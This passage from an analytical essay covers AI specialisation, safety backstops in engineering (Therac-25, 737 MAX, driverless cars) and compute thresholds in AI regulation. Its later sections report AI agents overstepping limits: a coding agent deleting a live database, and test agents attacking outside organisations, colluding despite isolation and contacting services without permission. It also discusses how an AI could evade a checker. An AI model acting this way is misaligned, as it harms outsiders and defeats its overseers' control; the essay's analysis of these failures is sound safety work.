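Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds much slower change. His main index, which adjusts the listed price per token for the capability of the models on sale, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of the fall came in 2025, and the index was roughly flat after that. At a 40% annual fall, a dollar buys about 1.7 times as much each year, so the payback time is about seven years. Part of the gap with Gundlach and colleagues arises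 because Zhu covers the whole market and they follow the cheapest models. But even for the cheapest models in the top quarter for capability, Zhu found that the price per token fell only about 57% a year, or 2.3-fold.

Buyers care more about the price of a finished task, and Zhu's data don't show whether that price has been falling. His token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which he applied to every earlier month. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind the most prominent rival estimate, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, a rate at which the payback time is 1.4 years. The evidence is therefore consistent with a payback time of anything from about a year and a half to seven years or more.

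The chip rule also omits two things that favour specialised models. The first is that they cost little to make. Developing a chip costs tens of millions of dollars, while the few GPU-hours needed to train a specialised model cost tens of dollars. Collecting examples and testing the model cost far more than training it, but still much less than developing a chip.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a general model at today's prices, and a specialised one would do the same work for $100,000 a year. If general prices fall fivefold a year, the general model becomes as cheap as the specialised one after about 17 months. By then the specialised model has saved about $420,000, which is the most the company could spend on making it without losing money. At Zhu's rate the limit is $1.3 million, and at 8% a year it is $8.7 million. For a company that spends $5,000 a year, the limit at the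 fivefold rate is about $2,100, which would pay Thompson and Spanuth's programmer for a week and a half. As with chips, whether specialising is worthwhile depends on volume, but the volume needed is far smaller.

The second omission is that a developer can remake the specialised model from each new general one. A chip's design is fixed once it is made, but the company can reuse its examples and tests whenever a better base model appears. Better models appear often, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Progress in general models therefore improves the specialised model too. It also reduces the savings from specialising, because the bill the company hopes to cut gets smaller each year unless usage grows enough to make up for it.

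Price may not decide whether buyers choose general or specialised models. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks of the length they complete half the time. At that rate, a task that costs $100 when a person does it would cost $3 with a general model. If a specialised model did it for 30 cents, the buyer would save $2.70. But if each failure cost $100 to put right, that saving would vanish once the specialised model failed on three more tasks in every hundred than the general model. Some buyers also want the best available model whatever it costs, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

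### What developers train and what customers use

General models have mostly won at the training stage. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model of 50 billion parameters, with about half its text drawn from financial sources. Within months, other researchers found that GPT-4, without any special financial training, beat it on several financial tasks, including questions that required arithmetic on company reports. This isn't a fair test of specialisation, because BloombergGPT was smaller and trained with far less computation, but it does reflect the choice a bank faced. Most specialised language models now start from a general one, as Ngo's point about shared faculties would suggest.

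Specialised training has held up better where the data aren't mainly text. The European weather centre runs a network that only predicts weather, and biologists use dedicated models to predict the shapes of proteins. A general model can call on such systems, just as it can pass a chess position to Stockfish. That arrangement looks much like Drexler's services.

Developers of general models have both merged models and split them, so a single decision of either kind is weak evidence of a trend. In September 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek merged its chat model and its coding model into one. In July 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team split a model that could answer either quickly or after long reasoning into two models, because each did better when trained separately.

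The largest models are also divided internally. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, which saves computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that among models with published weights, this design gave the best value at moderate and high cost, while undivided models remained better value at the lowest accuracy. Training determines what each "expert" does, and people often can't name its role. The experts don't specialise in subjects such as law or medicine. Ngo expected this sort of modularity to succeed, but it lacks the known, separate tasks that Drexler's safety argument relied on.

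Usage figures give little support to the idea that small models have taken over. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, analysed 100 trillion tokens with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in *State of AI* (2025). Among models with published weights, those under 15 billion parameters had been losing share to medium-sized and large models, even though developers kept releasing new small ones. But the study doesn't cover models that run on phones or on companies' own servers, where the Nvidia researchers expected small models to be most useful.

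Fine-tuned models were also rare in the one survey that gives a clear figure. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American companies in 2024 and found that only 9% of their models in production were fine-tuned. The survey is two years old in a market that changes quickly, and a count of models doesn't show how much work each one does. Still, the result suggests that most companies preferred to write a prompt. The idle-machine problem, the short payback times and the fact that writing a prompt takes an afternoon would each explain this.

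Products that combine several models are much more common. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasoned for longer. The router broke down on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. In December OpenAI removed automatic routing for users of its free and cheapest plans, who then got the fast model unless they selected the slower one. Both models were general, so the router controlled how much computation went into an answer rather than matching each question to a specialist in its subject.

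Agents show a similar pattern. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which its largest model at the time, Claude Opus 4, planned the work and gave searches to several copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's own test, the system did 90% better than Opus 4 working alone. But it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic found that the number of tokens explained most of the variation in performance on a related test. Dividing the work may therefore have helped mainly by letting the system use more tokens. Anthropic also said the approach was less suited to most coding tasks, because their parts depend too much on each other. Ngo had made the same objection to Drexler, using essays as the example.

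Specialised models have succeeded most clearly at frequent, well-defined jobs. In 2024 Apple put a model of about 3 billion parameters on its phones and laptops, with small sets of additional weights for jobs such as summarising and proofreading. The device loads whichever set the job needs. This closely resembles a microcontroller with its program installed, since every device carries the same base model and Apple fixes what each addition does. The company that makes the code editor Cursor trained its own model to predict a programmer's next edit, a job that comes up constantly and has to finish in a fraction of a second.

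The evidence up to late 2026 favours different forecasters on different questions. Ngo best predicted how developers would create AI's abilities, because a few companies train general models and almost everyone else starts from those. Drexler better predicted how products would organise work, provided that copies of one general model can count as separate services. The Nvidia researchers were right about small models for some high-volume jobs, but the public figures don't show these models becoming the default in agents. Sutton's lesson fits all of these outcomes, since every system learned its abilities from large amounts of data.

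## Whether engineers keep unreliable parts away from control

Somebody has to decide what AI models may do without a further check, whether a company runs one general model or a thousand specialised ones. The engineer who answered Shapira in 2023 expected designers to add backstops to AI, as they do with other parts they don't trust, and not to give it control authority until it was measurably more reliable.

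The thermal fuse in the engineer's water heater example breaks the circuit when it gets too hot, whatever made the microcontroller leave the heating element on, and a heater without power is safe. The autonomous car's microcontroller can cut off the AI model's control, but a car on a motorway isn't safe with nothing driving it, so its designers also need a second way of controlling it.

### How much a backstop helps

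Suppose, using invented figures, that a heater's microcontroller has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaving the element on, and the fuse has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not working when needed. If the two fail independently, the chance that the heater overheats each year is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Among a million heaters, about 1,000 microcontrollers fail each year and about one heater overheats.

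Now suppose that 5% of the microcontroller failures have a cause that also disables the fuse, such as a surge of current that welds both sets of contacts shut. The chance of overheating becomes 1/1,000 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,000), or about 51 heaters in a million. A fuse that failed a tenth as often would only reduce that to 50, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Safety engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause the beta factor.

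The fraction could be much larger when one AI model checks another. Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake in 1 task out of 100. If a checker independently misses 1% of those mistakes, a mistake gets through in 1 task out of 10,000. But if the checker is a copy of the same model, and half the mistakes come from a flaw that both copies learned in training, the checker will miss that half, and a mistake gets through in about 1 task out of 200.

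These calculations assume that failures happen by chance. An AI that wanted to cause harm could wait until the checker was likely to miss it, so the checker's average failure rate would greatly understate the risk. A thermal fuse doesn't have this weakness, provided the AI can't reach it or its wiring.

Backstops also weaken the other half of the engineer's prediction, because they let designers use less reliable controllers. If a manufacturer will accept one heater in a million overheating each year, then without a fuse it needs a microcontroller that fails no more than once in a million years of use. If it adds a fuse that fails one time in a thousand, the microcontroller can fail once in a thousand years. Engineers' habit of fitting backstops is therefore a reason to expect AI to get limited authority early, while it is still unreliable.

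### Why manufacturers fit them

Manufacturers add safeguards because they can be held liable for accidents, as well as because they distrust a part. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California held a toolmaker liable for an injury from a defective product without proof that the company had been careless, and European countries agreed on a similar rule in 1985. Such rules give a manufacturer a good reason to fit a cheap fuse if it might otherwise have to pay for house fires its products cause.

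Household appliances also have to pass safety tests. Under the international standard IEC 60335, testers disable the control that limits an appliance's temperature and check that it stays safe. A related standard, IEC 60730, grades software by how much safety depends on it, and its strictest class covers thermal cut-outs for closed water heaters. The heater's designer therefore probably needed protection separate from the main control, however reliable the microcontroller was. This supports Shapira's guess that a heater with a simpler circuit would also have had a fuse.

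IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial equipment, dates from 1998. It grades protective systems by how often they may fail. A system that rarely has to act must fail on fewer than 1 in 10 demands at the lowest grade and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at the highest. The standard covers all electronic systems, including programmable ones. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, describes how programmable systems changed safety engineering, which had concentrated on random hardware failures such as a worn-out relay. Software doesn't wear out, but every copy contains the same design mistakes, so a second copy doesn't protect against them.

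The inference from heaters to AI therefore depends on whether liability and certification will apply to AI too. Software companies have long used licence terms to limit what they owe for failures. A new European directive treats software, including AI, as a product for liability purposes, but it applies only to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

### What the standards allow AI to do

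According to a 2024 ISO/IEC report, established safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The report provisionally sorts technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. One AI system can span several classes. The C++ code underneath a neural network may belong in Class I, but a deep learning model more likely belongs in Class II or III.

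The scheme also grades how a product uses AI, from Level A, where the AI is part of a safety-related system, to Level D, where it is outside the safety function and can't affect it. At Level D, existing standards are enough, even for Class III technology. This resembles the engineer's idea of a powerful model with no authority over anything dangerous. The scheme lets a model keep learning in service only at Level D, much as the engineer proposed freezing the weights of any model with authority.

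But an AI that controls a machine won't easily qualify for Level D. If it ran a heater badly, the fuse would have to act more often, with a small chance of failing each time. ISO/IEC assign Level C to AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and they still know of no adequate methods for Class III AI at that level.

For AI that does have some control, ISO/IEC suggest a conventional backup controller, a conventional limiter that keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range, or several models that vote. If a monitor itself uses AI, its developer has to justify claiming that it is independent of the model it monitors. Different training data, teams and hardware make shared failures less likely. A crude limiter can restrict the AI so much that it behaves like the limiter, and the manufacturer then loses the commercial benefit of using AI.

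The document is only a report, so it doesn't oblige manufacturers to do anything. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further for cars. It covers a developer's argument that a system is safe, repeated review of that argument once cars are on the road, and new approval after retraining. For other products, *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes a planned specification with requirements both for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that guard AI. Work on it began in Germany in February 2025. One part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, after companies had already begun selling AI agents.

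### The interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked

Engineers have also removed backup safeguards. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, radiation therapy machines made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were based on machines that hospitals already used without computers. Software made them more convenient, but they kept the hardware interlocks that block the beam when the machine is in an unsafe state. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and decided not to include all of the earlier hardware interlocks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting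 from the Therac-6 program.

In 1983, AECL carried out a safety analysis of a machine that relied heavily on software. The analysis covered hardware failures but left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

The Therac-20 had the same software error that investigators later linked to deaths in Tyler, Texas. Leveson and Turner explain that the machine's interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone. Nobody recognised the problem until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together, but very little evidence about the software alone.

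This is a problem for the engineer's claim that unreliability shows up immediately in prototypes and product tests. A backstop can hide the failures it prevents unless somebody records each time it acts and finds out why. A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent by dropping human review after an accident-free year without counting the errors that reviewers had caught.

AECL also treated each accident as the result of a separate fault. After the overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a small switch, changed the switch and told users that the machine was now safer. In February 1986 it told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. Three more patients received overdoses in the next eleven months. The 1987 changes included a hardware circuit to stop the beam after one pulse at an unsafe level. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit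 as independent protection against hardware failures and software errors.

Backups are hard to keep independent of the controllers they guard. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective published 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup can fail for the same reason as the controller.

### The 737 MAX and its single sensor

On the 737 MAX airliner, Boeing gave control to software that depended on a sensor with a known history of failure. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down when it appeared to be too high. It relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from this sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346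 people in total.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), compares the airliner's MCAS with the version Boeing had already built for a military refuelling tanker.

| | Tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One at a time |
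| Movements per activation | One | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement at a time |
| How pilots could override it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out an emergency procedure |

Boeing therefore knew how to build a safer version. The 737 MAX carried two sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble. In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor.

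Boeing also expanded the system's authority. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at lower speeds. An international review found that Boeing had not updated some of its certification documents to describe the change. A company could expand an existing AI agent's authority in the same way by connecting it to the company's payment system without repeating the safety analysis.

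Boeing ultimately relied on pilots to counter MCAS if it activated when it shouldn't. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not report this to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2016 it obtained the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual, so pilots had to counter a system that many of them had never heard of.

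The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributes much of this to cost. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the 737 MAX without simulator training. In 2013 its employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and they planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system. Boeing replies that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new. The FAA had also delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules.

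Certification usually gives manufacturers a reason to add safeguards, but it also gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS, a new flight-control system on the 737 Max, look minor. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported that the FAA later required MCAS to take data from two sensors before the aircraft could return to service.

Two disasters can't show how often engineers neglect backstops, because people don't write long reports about backstops that worked. But the two cases do show that professional caution isn't always enough to prevent this neglect. Both companies were experienced and worked in regulated industries where everyone knew that a failure could kill people.

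### Driverless cars and software agents

Driverless cars have come closest to the engineer's forecast. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and opening a service to the public, so a company gains authority in stages. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with a benchmark for human drivers and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. Waymo has an interest in the result, but this is the kind of measurement the engineer had in mind.

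Backstops still failed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a collision, but the car's software had misclassified the type of collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year.

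An agent that runs commands on a company's servers needs no comparable permit. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. After the failure, Replit began separating customers' live databases from their development databases, which is a standard precaution in software engineering.

The person who grants an agent authority is often its user. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users may have learned which jobs were safe or grown tired of approving each step. The engineer's forecast covered the behavior of product designers but not of customers who can switch the safeguards off.

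Software has an advantage over heaters and aircraft because people can often undo a mistake. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code and test changes before using them, so an agent that is often wrong can still be worth using. Good engineering practice allows such an agent to have authority over a draft program, but not over the only copy of a database.

The forecast is also vague about how reliable a part must be to be given authority. Coding agents in 2026 are far more reliable than those of 2023, so in one sense they earned their authority, but they are still far less reliable than a microcontroller, the engineer's own standard of comparison. The engineer counted approving expenses as authority, so changing a live database surely counts too. On that reading, the forecast has done well for driverless cars and badly for software agents.

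### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Several of the most serious failures happened while companies were still testing or training their systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents had authority to act only inside the test. From 11 to 13 July, these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and that it then moved to contain them.

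METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August that found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI therefore lacked the guarantee against collusion that the engineer's plan for containing a treacherous AI required. However, METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

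Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Some of the breaches happened as early as April. Anthropic said it had configured the tests incorrectly. At the end of August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

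In these cases tests exposed unreliable AI, as the engineer expected, but they also harmed outsiders. A faulty heater on a test bench can damage little beyond the bench, whereas an agent that can affect outside computers already has control authority, even if its developer calls the exercise a test.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and on 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had said that it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this pause to the September incident,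 while the Associated Press linked it to earlier ones in which agents had probed American government websites.

The September pause fits the engineer's account in one respect. A model without tools can still write an answer, but it can't act on other systems, so OpenAI was withdrawing control authority from models it no longer trusted, even though it had strong reasons to avoid delay.

The order of events fits less well, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave their agents authority first and took some of it away after finding the agents unreliable. OpenAI's first pause had ended before the incident of 20 September, much as AECL put the Therac-25 back into use after each repair. The comparison is only partial, because OpenAI's second response was much broader than its first.

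The pauses are also weak evidence of motive, because a company that cared only about its reputation would have paused too after its agents attacked another firm in public view. A later decision is more informative. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given. OpenAI acted on a test result before any customer had the model, which is what the engineer said competent designers would do. But it was already facing a Senate inquiry over the July attack, and it might have decided differently on the same test result a year earlier.

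Greater capability hasn't reliably brought this kind of dependability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra with safeguards that refuse advanced cyber requests, relying on them to make up for a model that was less dependable than Sol on this measure.

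OpenAI says it will resume the paused work only when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place. An engineer would set a stricter condition by requiring a measured failure rate. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road, but there is no agreed benchmark for how often an AI agent may exceed its authority.

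## What past controls on technology suggest about governing AI

Lawmakers had no agreed way to measure how dangerous or unreliable an AI model was, so they based their rules for powerful models on the amount of computation developers use to train them, which is easier to count. The US government took a similar approach to computer exports in the 1990s and had to raise its limit repeatedly.

### Export limits on fast computers

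The US government wanted to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons programmes without stopping ordinary trade. It scored each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence to send a machine above a certain score to certain countries. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), says the score reflects a machine's raw speed, not how fast it will do a particular job.

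*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traced the limits. The first two rows of the table below give the government's definition of a supercomputer. The other rows apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India. Military buyers in those countries faced a lower limit until August 2000.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
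|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, and from 1994 to 2002 it doubled about every 14 months. Ordinary chips were improving so fast that any fixed limit soon covered office computers. In 1999, according to the Arms Control Association, a desktop computer with a Pentium III chip scored about 1,300, and Intel expected to sell chips scoring above 5,000 the following year. By 2004 most new desktops scored between 6,000 and 12,000, so many of them would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

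Officials responded by setting the limit just above the speed of the machines manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. Federal Register (2000), the government's official journal, called this "a realistic and enforceable control level". The 2002 limit matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

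These export control thresholds had little to do with military needs. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an often-told story that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer of 958 MTOPS. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO calculated that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's computing requirements.

Buyers could also get around the limit by clustering, or linking many small computers to work as one large one, because the licence rules covered each machine separately. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the limit the government had just set. Twenty of that summer's fastest mass-market chips had roughly the same combined theoretical performance. One centre in India advertised its own cluster design while on an American list of buyers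 with suspected links to weapons programmes.

GAO's auditors were not convinced that such fast improvement made computers impossible to control. The 1996 limits relied on a Stanford University study's claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, but GAO found no empirical evidence for this in the study. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the foreign market and had to follow American rules, so countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions.

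In 2002 the government justified its new limit by naming ten companies that would soon sell the 32-chip server. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had relied largely on what the industry told it. The previous year it had received only 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and approved all but one. Clusters were also an imperfect substitute, because they were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that they did not match a single large machine. Technology overtook the early limits, but the government raised some later limits before it had to, at the sellers' request.

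Enforcement was also weak. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and was fined $8.5 million, the maximum. American inspectors were supposed to visit exported machines, but China decided when they could come, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding. Inspectors who did visit could confirm where a computer was, but not what its owner used it for.

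The government also kept using MTOPS long after experts had turned against it. The score depended mostly on a chip's clock rate and left out how fast data moved between the chip, its memory and other machines. The Stanford study called it a poor basis for export controls in 1995. But Congress wrote MTOPS into a law in 1997, which made it hard to drop. The government did not replace it until 2006 (GAO, *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*, 2006).

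The United States tried to deal with clustering directly when it restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that calculated just as fast but had slower connections. A year later the government dropped the connection test and restricted those chips too. By then Chinese companies had bought many of them, including the H800s on which DeepSeek trained a model that rivalled the leading American ones.

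### Compute thresholds in AI law

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties apply. For AI models, this amount is the total number of operations used in training, regardless of how fast the developer's computers perform them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. A thousand of these chips would take about a year to reach 10^25 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

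The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", although its developer can argue otherwise. The developer has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

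American thresholds are ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with the same threshold in 2024, partly because he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous. The following year he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which also uses 10^26. In force since January 2026, it requires developers to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, with heavier duties for companies that earn more than $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

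In both these laws and the export limits, the threshold stays the same while computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, enough to go from 10^25 to 10^26 in 20 months. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025.

Clustering is less of a problem for a training-compute threshold than it was for the MTOPS limit, because splitting a training run across 10,000 small computers takes at least as many operations as running it on one large machine. Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences. When ordinary computers passed the MTOPS limit, the government had to either license office equipment or give up control of it. A medium-sized developer that passes 10^25 operations has to test its model and file reports, which may be a burden but doesn't make the rule pointless for the largest developers.

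Unlike the export limit, a compute threshold might also need to come down, because developers can reach a given ability with less computation as algorithms improve. If the amount they need fell threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years, and California's rules would no longer cover a model with that ability. Heim and Koessler accept that it isn't obvious which way a threshold should move. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, since it brings in more small developers, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let more capable models fall below it.

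DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows how this can happen. Training compute is usually estimated as six operations per parameter in use per training token. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters in use at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a third of the European threshold, yet V3 performed about as well as some models far above the threshold.

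### Hooker's objection and the replies

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, anticipated this kind of problem in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), where she called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict well which abilities will appear at which scale. No model in use at the time met the American threshold, so the rule addressed dangers lawmakers expected from future models and did nothing about harms from existing ones.

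*The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere's paper for policymakers, draws on her essay and recommends thresholds that change over time, additional measures of risk, and clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere develops models that such laws could cover, so it has an interest in the outcome.

Her critics mostly agree that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they would still use it for a narrower purpose. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold as a first filter to pick out models for regulators to examine. The precautions a developer must take would then depend on tests of what its model can do. They prefer compute for the first step because a developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider such as a cloud company can check it, and small developers fall below the threshold automatically. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar position and opposes using compute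 to decide whether a developer may go ahead with something risky.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives a practical reason to keep compute thresholds. The most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. The DeepSeek example is consistent with this, because V3 matched abilities that larger models already had. A compute threshold can give regulators early warning of a new ability, but it can't keep that ability from spreading to cheaper models later.

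In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI had found that it gained more from additional training after the first large run, especially in step-by-step reasoning, than from making that first run bigger. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, since OpenAI would eventually need to scale up both. In the meantime, a regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above the more capable GPT-5.

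This is a stronger objection to ranking models by compute than to using compute as a filter, since a filter only has to catch both models. It does undermine Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only the first large training run. They gave that advice because later training usually added around 1% to the compute used, and at most about 14%, in the cases they knew of. By July 2025, xAI was saying it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the first run. The European and Californian laws include later training, which has turned out to be the safer choice.

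Developers might also deliberately train with less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives them one more reason to do so. That reason is probably small for a company that already wants to reduce training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars. Heim and Koessler add that a developer who cuts compute but keeps the same methods also gets a less capable model. Distillation is a more plausible way around the rule. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that a smaller model distilled from a larger one could be nearly as capable and still fall under 10^25. The EU can still place the smaller model in the higher-risk group because of its abilities, which American export officials could not do for a cluster of unlicensed computers.

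The history of MTOPS shows why the wording of these laws matters. The European Commission can change its threshold, or add other measures, without new legislation. In California, a state agency reviews the definition every year, but only the legislature can change it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that lawmakers plan from the start for replacing the measure as well as the threshold.

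### Encryption and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. In practice they could easily export only software with keys of up to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key to a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's web browser by trying possible keys for eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key is 65,536 times harder to find. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

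Faster chips therefore made the limit on keys obsolete, as they had the limit on computers, but encryption software was also much easier to copy than computers. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version back into computers.

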